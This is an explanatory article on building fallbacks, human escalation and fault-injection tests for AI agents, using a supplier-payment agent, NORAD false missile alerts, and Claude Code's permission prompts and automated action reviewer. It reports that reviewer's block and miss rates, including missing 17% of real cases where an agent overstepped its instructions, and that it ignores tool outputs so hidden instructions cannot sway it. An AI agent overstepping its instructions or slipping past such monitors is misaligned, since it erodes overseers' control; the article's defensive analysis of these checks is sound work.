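Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. It will require these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). A false signal from a database seems to fall within this requirement.

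The EU AI Act lets providers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but leaves them free to use other methods. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Article 15 sets no threshold for falling back and doesn't say how independent a backup must be. National regulators may supply some of that detail. For example, the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's regulator, covers redundancy and backup plans.

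The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the company would still choose the fallback.

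## Handing the decision to a person

A fallback can hold the suspicious payments, but somebody still has to find out which account number is right. If the payment agent has no other evidence, it has to hand the case to a staff member. This helps only if that person has the means and the time to learn something the agent doesn't know.

### From trigger to answer

Typical triggers for escalation are a conflict between two sources, an unusually large change in a value, and an action that would be hard to undo. The payment agent might escalate when the database and last month's payment show different account numbers, when an invoice is five times the supplier's average, or when it is about to pay a supplier for the first time. If these rules flag 2% of invoices and the agent handles 50 invoices an hour, it escalates one case an hour.

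The case should go to someone who can find out the answer and has no stake in what it is. A buyer who needs the supplier's goods by Friday has a reason to release the payment, so an accountant is a better choice.

The reviewer then needs evidence to judge. A message that gives only the supplier's name, the amount and the words "bank details verified" encourages the reviewer to click "approve". A better message shows both account numbers and where each came from, notes that the synchronisation job changed 2,000 records overnight, and includes the telephone number from the signed contract. It should include the original records as well as the agent's summary, because a summary can use true details to support a false conclusion, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests.

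Besides approving or rejecting a payment, the reviewer should be able to correct the number, ask for more evidence, hold every payment that relies on the same source, and stop the agent. Otherwise, a reviewer who realises that the whole database is wrong can only reject payments one by one.

The deadline depends on when a delay starts to cost money. If the invoice is due in two days, the accountant might have an hour before the case moves to a deputy, and the deputy another hour before it moves to a manager. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if none of them answers. Silence should not count as approval of a changed account number, so the agent keeps holding the payment.

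In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If there is no user to ask, the program ends the run.

### A reviewer who sees only the false data

Suppose the company has a clerk check every payment before it goes out, using a screen that takes its data from the supplier database. After the faulty synchronisation, the clerk and the agent both see a correctly formatted account number beside a "bank details verified" label. Even a careful clerk cannot detect the error from the screen. The clerk is not an independent check on the agent, because both rely on the same data.

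An experienced accountant may remember that a supplier uses a different bank from the one shown on the screen, and that memory is a separate source. But hardly anyone remembers 2,000 account numbers, so the clerk needs evidence the synchronisation could not have altered, such as the supplier's answer by telephone.

The US officers who dealt with false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 had such evidence. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor while the radars tracked the missile itself. The satellites and one radar system also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so officers could check NORAD's analysis against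 data from the sensors.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live display. The staff could not immediately tell that it was false and began the procedures for a mass attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter, which Odom forwarded. According to Brown, officers at two other command posts noticed discrepancies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no evidence of the launches.

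Brown says that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the alert still led ten fighters to take off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

The next year's fault was in the messages NORAD sent out. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages reporting zero missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and soon 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) notes that the false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff had no sign of an attack.

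According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers rejected the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third reasons depended on luck. If the fault had sent every command post the same believable data, the officers would have had only the sensors to check it against.

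SAC had meanwhile ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater consider this prudent, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape and starting the engines did not commit anyone to an attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific also took off as a precaution, but it did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the emergency conference had already set its takeoff in motion. An escalation path therefore also needs a way to cancel the steps it has started.

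NORAD then installed software to recognise the fault, but the software did not immediately detect it when it returned on 6 June. The officers again found the error by comparing the display with the sensors. SAC had previously told its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. It now told the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. The command posts also kept voice circuits open so that they could check a suspicious display with one another. NORAD built a separate site for testing software to prevent another mix-up like the one in November, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

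Following written procedures would not always have led to the right decision. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979) says in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have called in the president's senior advisers. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

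Brown told Carter that the November incident was reassuring about human judgement, but the political scientist Scott Sagan is less optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tensions were fairly low in November 1979, which made people sceptical from the start. The incidents are good evidence that trained officers can reject a false display when they have working sensors to compare it with, but they provide little evidence about what officers would do with only the display.

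### When all the cases arrive at once

NORAD brought in senior people only when it had to. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. There were four at the next level, which included more senior officers, and none at the top level, which would have included the president. Escalating in stages like this works as long as the duty officers at the first level can keep up.

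Suppose the company has two reviewers. Each spends ten minutes on a case, including a five-minute call to the supplier, so together they clear 12 an hour. They normally receive one. After the faulty synchronisation, every account number differs from the last confirmed one, and the agent sends them all 50 invoices an hour:

backlog = (cases arriving per hour − cases cleared per hour) × hours

After six hours, (50 − 12) × 6 = 228 cases are waiting, with payments worth $912,000. The reviewers will need 19 working hours to reach the newest case. Even if somebody repairs the database at that point and the reviewers go back to receiving one new case an hour, they will need about 21 more working hours (228 ÷ 11) to catch up, or more than two and a half working days.

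The company would need nine reviewers to keep pace, and on a normal day they would have almost nothing to do. The two existing reviewers could also keep pace by spending 2.4 minutes on each case. That isn't long enough for the telephone call, which is the only independent part of the review, so they would probably skip it and decide from the screen.

The robotaxis that waited for human confirmation during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 were in a queue of this kind. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. By December it was using the same procedure for a larger service, and the power cut affected nearly a third of the city.

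Waymo's update tells its cars about regional power cuts, which is meant to let them cross unlit junctions more decisively. This seems a better solution than hiring enough staff to answer every car separately. The drawback is that when a car misjudges a junction, a person is less likely to be able to correct it. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. It blames the congestion mainly on the outage and the failed traffic lights. It doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't work out how far short its capacity fell.

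### How well people review

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. Studies disagree about how strong this bias is.

One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary practice, because few real products would start perfectly and then make so many mistakes, but they suggest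 that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in pathology, where experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it wrongly contradicted an expert must have been higher. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the errors they caused larger.

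People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) gave people at the US Military Academy and members of the public advice from an AI, and recorded who changed their answers. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A reviewer in the invoice example could likewise dismiss a genuine warning about an account number.

The study setting probably explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks that matched their own work. An accountant who will have to explain a lost payment may therefore do better than the worst results suggest.

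People were also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help. Including the contract's telephone number in the payment agent's message would probably help the reviewer more than a paragraph of reasons for treating the account as correct.

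The system can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians. Withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the clinicians also missed more cases that they should have caught. It would not have helped with the faulty synchronisation, because the agent had no reason to be unsure.

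### Permission prompts

Coding agents give people a more repetitive role. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. To find out whether people are paying attention, somebody has to plant a bad request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

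Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and, like the online workers in the survey, had little to lose, so professionals protecting their own code would probably catch more. It seems less likely that they would avoid the decline over a long session.

A tired second reviewer would also have added little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

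Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and are about something the user cares about. But a user can reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people notice.

The automated reviewer would probably not protect the company in the invoice example. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not tool outputs, so that instructions hidden in those outputs can't influence it. It would therefore see only an instruction to pay suppliers and an agent paying them. Anthropic also found that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

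### Asking less often and giving reviewers more power

These results are strong evidence against asking a person to approve every action. People approve almost everything, pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, and then find ways to avoid them. Anthropic says 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more freedom as they gain experience. The information shown to an approver can also be wrong, either by accident or because somebody falsified it.

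Dropping human review of payments would be a mistake, because a call to the supplier can reveal an error that none of the company's software can detect. The company can instead change what it asks reviewers to do.

The system can start by referring fewer payments to a person. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, someone who approves all 400 payments a day will see a wrong one about every 25 working days. On the earlier figures, about 1 in 51 changed account numbers is false. A reviewer who sees only the changed account numbers has more reason to look closely, and has time to check by telephone.

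Cases with a shared cause can go to the reviewers as one case. After the faulty synchronisation, they would receive a single message about the 2,000 changed records instead of 50 messages an hour. They could call ten suppliers chosen at random, which would take two people about 25 minutes. If a share *q* of the new numbers is wrong, the chance that all ten suppliers confirm their numbers is

(1 − *q*)¹⁰

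This is zero if every number is wrong, and about 3% if 30% are wrong.

Grouping is safer for holding payments than for releasing them. Suppose 30 account numbers change because two banks merge, and a fraudster alters one other record so that it appears in the same group. Ten random calls would have only about a 32% chance (10 ÷ 31) of reaching the fraudulent record. If the reviewers then approved the whole group, they would probably pay the fraudster. A few matching answers are a good reason to suspect a harmless cause, but each changed number still needs its own confirmation before any money moves.

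The reviewer should confirm the facts through a channel that neither the agent nor the database can alter. They could open the bank's payment record directly instead of reading the agent's copy, and take the supplier's phone number from the paper contract. This also guards against a false escalation message, because the reviewer doesn't rely on it for the facts.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the whole process. Suppose a reviewer sees both account numbers for every payment but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones, like Anthropic's testers. With power only to reject single payments, the reviewer would block about 41 of the 300 wrong payments made in six hours. With power to stop the agent, one catch is enough. The chance of at least one catch in *n* payments is

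1 − (1 − 0.136)*ⁿ*

which is about 77% after ten payments and 95% after 20. The agent makes 20 payments in 24 minutes, so the company would probably lose less than $80,000 instead of more than $1 million.

The calculation assumes that each payment gives the reviewer a new chance to notice. If the reviewer sees only the database, the chance is close to zero every time, and a stop button makes no difference. The button is also much less useful against a fraudster who changes one record, because the reviewer gets only one chance.

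### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duties start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
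- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The stop button gives the payment agent's reviewers one of the powers they need. The requirement on automation bias is weaker, since knowing about the bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or better evidence. Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle and no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't explicitly require that the reviewer have evidence from outside the system, although it is hard to see how anyone could detect a silent failure without it.

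Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The second person can catch the first person's mistakes, but if the database has the wrong name for a photograph, both can correctly confirm that the faces match and still identify the wrong person.

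## Testing whether checks and fallbacks work

Nobody notices when the payment agent's fallback stops working, because nothing uses it on a normal day, whereas suppliers complain within days if the agent itself stops. The stored list of confirmed account numbers could be empty for months, and the company would find out only when it needed the list.

### How often to test a standby

Suppose a fallback breaks silently *r* times a year, and the company tests it every *T* years and repairs any fault it finds. A break can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the fallback stays broken for half the interval:

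share of time unavailable ≈ *r* × *T* ÷ 2

A check or fallback that fails once a year and is tested every three months will be broken without anyone knowing 12.5% of the time (1 × 0.25 ÷ 2), or about one day in eight. Monthly tests lower this to about 4%, and weekly tests to about 1%.

A fuller formula from MIT OpenCourseWare also accounts for defects that the test does not examine and for time lost to testing and repairs. Suppose the company tests whether the software switches to the stored list, but not whether the numbers in the list are right. If there is a 5% chance that they are wrong, the fallback is unusable 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125 = 16.9% of the time with quarterly tests. Weekly tests reduce this to 5.9%, but running the same test more often cannot bring it below 5%.

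Testing too often also has a cost. If each test takes the fallback out of service for a time *d*, the lost share is *d* ÷ *T*, and the total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*d* ÷ *r*)

For a two-hour test and one failure a year, that is about every eight days. People can also make mistakes during a test, such as forgetting to switch the fallback back on. *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, by McWilliams and Martz, includes four types of human error in its model for standby safety systems like those in nuclear power plants.

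The simple formula covers only failures that happen while the fallback is waiting. *Use of a Monte Carlo algorithm to establish an improved method*, a study of nuclear plant components, separates those failures from ones caused by switching the component on. Amazon's fallback in 2001 failed because it was switched on, when every web server started querying the same database. Testing one server every day would not have revealed the problem, because one server's queries were harmless.

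### A fault-injection test

Fault injection means putting a known fault into a system to see how it responds. For an agent, a test has six steps:

1. Set up a copy of the system that cannot affect anything real, and run it on correct data. This shows whether the agent can do the task and how often its checks raise false alarms.
2. Choose a signal on which an action depends, such as a supplier's account number.
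3. Replace it with a plausible false value. Another supplier's account number is a good choice, whereas a row of zeros would test only the format check.
4. Record the true value where neither the agent nor the reviewers can see it.
5. Run the agent and confirm that it received the false value. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, 118 of 2,100 planned faults never occurred because the agent didn't make the call they targeted.
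6. Score what the system did, using the payment records and not the agent's own report.

The company needs several measurements, because a system can do well on one and badly on another:

- Detection rate: the share of false values received that set off a check.
- Wrong actions: the number and value of payments to wrong accounts.
- Time to fallback: the time from the first false value to the switch.
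- Successful escalation: the share of escalated cases in which the reviewer finds the true value before the deadline.
- False alarms: the share of correct values that set off a check.

Suppose the testers alter 100 records, the agent receives 96 of them, and its checks catch 90. The detection rate is 90 ÷ 96, or 94%. An agent that held every payment would score 100%, and the testers could tell it was useless only by counting its false alarms.

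### A test plan for the invoice example

The company could run these tests on a copy of its payment system connected to a dummy bank, with staff playing the suppliers on the phone.

| Run | What the testers change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary day | One supplier really changes banks | The agent holds that payment and makes all the others |
| 2. One false record | One account number | The agent holds the payment, and a reviewer gets the right number by telephone |
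| 3. Faulty synchronisation | All 2,000 account numbers, but not the labels | The circuit breaker opens within about five minutes, the agent pays from the stored list, and reviewers receive one message |
| 4. Second source corrupted too | As in run 3, with the same false numbers in the stored list | The change check finds nothing, but the cap on payments to new accounts stops the agent after about $20,000 |
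| 5. Nobody answers | As in run 2, but the supplier doesn't pick up | The payment stays on hold and the case moves to a deputy |
| 6. Intermittent fault | The testers repair the database after run 3, then break it again | The agent returns to normal only after its test look-ups succeed, and falls back again when the fault returns |

Run 4 is the most informative because it removes the comparison the other defences rely on. The cap should still work if it gets each supplier's payment history from the bank. If it gets the history from the stored list, the false numbers will look familiar and the agent will keep paying. The company might not notice this dependence from a diagram of the system.

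The testers should repeat run 4 with a single supplier. One $4,000 payment will not reach the cap, so the money will probably go to the wrong account. This run measures how long the company takes to discover the loss, which will help it decide whether to also telephone a few randomly chosen suppliers.

The plan includes cases where the agent should carry on, switch to another source, or stop. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for testing how agents recover from tool failures, similarly distinguishes tasks where the original route still works, tasks that need a different route, and tasks with no valid route. A test without all three can give a high score to a poor strategy, such as always retrying when every fault in the test is temporary.

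### Three benchmarks

Several published benchmarks inject faults into agents' tools. Three from 2026 differ in the faults they inject and what they count as success: *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), and ToolBench-X, introduced in *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

| | ReliabilityBench | ToolRobustBench | ToolBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|
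| Faults | Timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed formats and stale data, plus reworded requests | Altered tool descriptions, unclear requests, corrupted outputs and runtime failures | Outdated specifications, garbled calls, failed executions, changed output formats and conflicting sources |
| Main measure | Whether the task ends in the right state, including on repeated runs | Whether the call succeeds, and the stage at which it first goes wrong | Whether the agent reaches the known answer |
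| Size | 2 models, 1,280 runs | 7 models, 15,456 records | 12 models, 1,106 tasks |
| Main result | 96.3% success with mixed faults | 45.5% success with corrupted outputs | 51.3% success for the best model |

These success rates are not comparable. ToolRobustBench altered every case in its corrupted conditions, whereas each tool call in ReliabilityBench's main tests had a 15–20% chance of a fault, so many runs probably had none. Many of ReliabilityBench's faults also produced an error message, and a retry could fix them.

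ReliabilityBench's headline result, a drop in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the requests, not from faulty tools. When Gupta tested faults separately, success was 98.8% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.8% with rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by only four successes. The benchmark mixes stale data, the fault on its list that most resembles a wrong account number, in with other faults and gives no separate result for it. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

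ToolRobustBench shows the effect of false data more clearly. Average success was 97.9% on clean tasks, 91.8% with altered tool descriptions, 77.3% with unclear requests, 68.8% with runtime failures and 45.5% with corrupted outputs. Among individual faults, missing evidence had the lowest success rate, at 14.2%.

Some of those cases may have been impossible to solve. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 outputs with missing evidence. The person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 mild cases but in only 7 of the 20 severe ones. When the answer can't be recovered, an agent should say so, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because it requires the original answer. The 14.2% therefore understates how well agents handle missing data.

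Combined faults were usually harder than either fault alone. In five pairings at medium strength, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder fault of each pair alone. Each combination of model, pairing and strength had only 16 cases, but the result still supports including a run like run 4, because testing two faults separately may not show what happens when they occur together.

Every task in ToolBench-X has at least one route to the right answer, but agents averaged only about 32% when sources conflicted, the hazard most relevant to the cross-checks a payment agent needs. After the first failed call, most models retried the same tool more often than they did anything else. Tian and colleagues found that neither retrying nor switching tools was strongly linked to success. Success seems to depend on whether the response suits the fault.

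They then tested five models on 200 of the tasks. Success rates were about 35 to 50 percentage points lower with faulty tools than with clean ones. Telling an agent what was wrong after it failed raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while giving it ten more rounds without this information raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points. The researchers conclude that agents mainly struggle to diagnose the fault. That is plausible, but the prompt also told agents without a hint to retry a failed tool at most once, which may explain part of the gap. *Bench2Robust* likewise reports a 16.8-point gain on retail tasks from giving agents structured information about recovery.

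This suggests that a company's error messages and alerts should specify what is wrong. Specific messages don't solve the problem of silent failures, because software can't describe a fault it hasn't detected.

### Why clean tests say little about corrupted data

An agent that believes everything its tools return can get full marks on a clean task, because the task tests whether it picks the right tool and reads the result correctly, not whether it would question a false result. Removing the payment agent's change check would not lower its score on such a task and might even raise it, because the agent would no longer hold up genuine changes of bank.

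The ToolRobustBench results show that a model can do well on clean tasks but much worse when outputs are corrupted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-Plus all scored 100% on clean tasks, but 56.8%, 51.2% and 38.0%, respectively, with corrupted outputs. GPT-5.4-mini made a few mistakes on clean tasks but scored 50.3% with corrupted outputs, well ahead of Qwen-Plus.

Scores on clean tasks are still useful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest score on clean tasks, at 92.7%, and also the lowest with corrupted outputs, at 31.9%. A poor clean score is a good reason to reject an agent, though even a perfect score is not enough to trust it.

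### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the payment system catches the false account number in all 300 trials of run 2. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* = 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no failures occur, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Gupta similarly says that measuring rare failures precisely may take more than 10,000 runs.

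The trials also have to be independent. Changing the same supplier's number to the same false value 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. Run 3 alters 2,000 records but tests the circuit breaker only once.

The limit applies only to the kinds of fault the company tested, in roughly the same proportions. If all 300 trials changed the account number and left the stored list unchanged, they provide no evidence about run 4.

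An attacker makes this limitation much more serious. If one false record in 1,000 would get past every check, 300 random trials would have only about a 26% chance of including such a record. A fraudster doesn't choose at random, and may work out which record to use from the rules, a former employee or watching which attempts fail. The small shifts in risk scores that Wu and colleagues' monitor missed are an example of such a gap.

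To look for such gaps, the company could give testers the system's design and the access a dishonest employee would have, and challenge them to get one payment through on the test copy. A payment that gets through reveals a real weakness, but even if the testers fail, a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed.

### Live drills

A test copy can differ from the real system in ways nobody has noticed. It may run newer software, handle less traffic or use a password that still works on the copy but has expired on the live system. A live drill avoids these differences by testing the defence on the real system during normal service.

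The British bank Monzo maintains a separate backup bank, Monzo Stand-in, which it describes as a last resort. LeadDev's summary of a talk by Monzo engineers says that the main bank runs on Amazon's cloud and the backup on Google's, and that the engineers designed the backup to be tested constantly in production and to take over within seconds. AWS's *Monzo case study* adds that the backup uses different code and covers only the most important functions. These differences make it less likely to share a software fault with the main bank.

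Lawson and Chatfield (2025), in *How Monzo tolerates full cloud outages*, put the cost of running the bank's backup at about 1% of its cloud spending. Fewer than 1% of the engineers' software changes were to the backup. These are the bank's own figures. The backup's most notable use was during a two-hour critical incident. The engineers warn that the design may not suit everyone and consider it most practical where a two-hour outage would be intolerable.

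Stand-in protects against outages but may offer less protection against false data. The bank updates this backup in near real time so that customers see the right balance. But if the main system accepted a false record, the backup could receive it almost immediately. A drill could show that the backup takes over quickly without showing that its data is correct.

Live drills can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In November 1979, NORAD's test data reached a live display and set off a real alert. If the payment company planted a false account number in its live database and the checks missed it, the agent would send real money to that account.

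The company can limit this risk by planting the number of an account it owns, so that any payment the checks miss stays with the company. It should alter one supplier's number at a time, have the software restore the true number after a few hours, and pay the supplier separately if the drill causes a delay. One person outside the payments team should know about the drill, be able to stop it, and check afterwards that the true number is back.

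One such drill a week would give 52 trials a year. If the system caught every planted number, the company could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below about 6%, so it would need many more trials on the test copy. But the drills would also test the live connections and the people who review the alerts.

The planted changes would also affect how reviewers work. With 52 of them added to the usual 51 changes a year, roughly half of the alerts would involve a false number, which should give reviewers more reason to look closely. But reviewers might start to assume that an alert is only a drill, so the company should reveal a drill only after the reviewer has telephoned the supplier.
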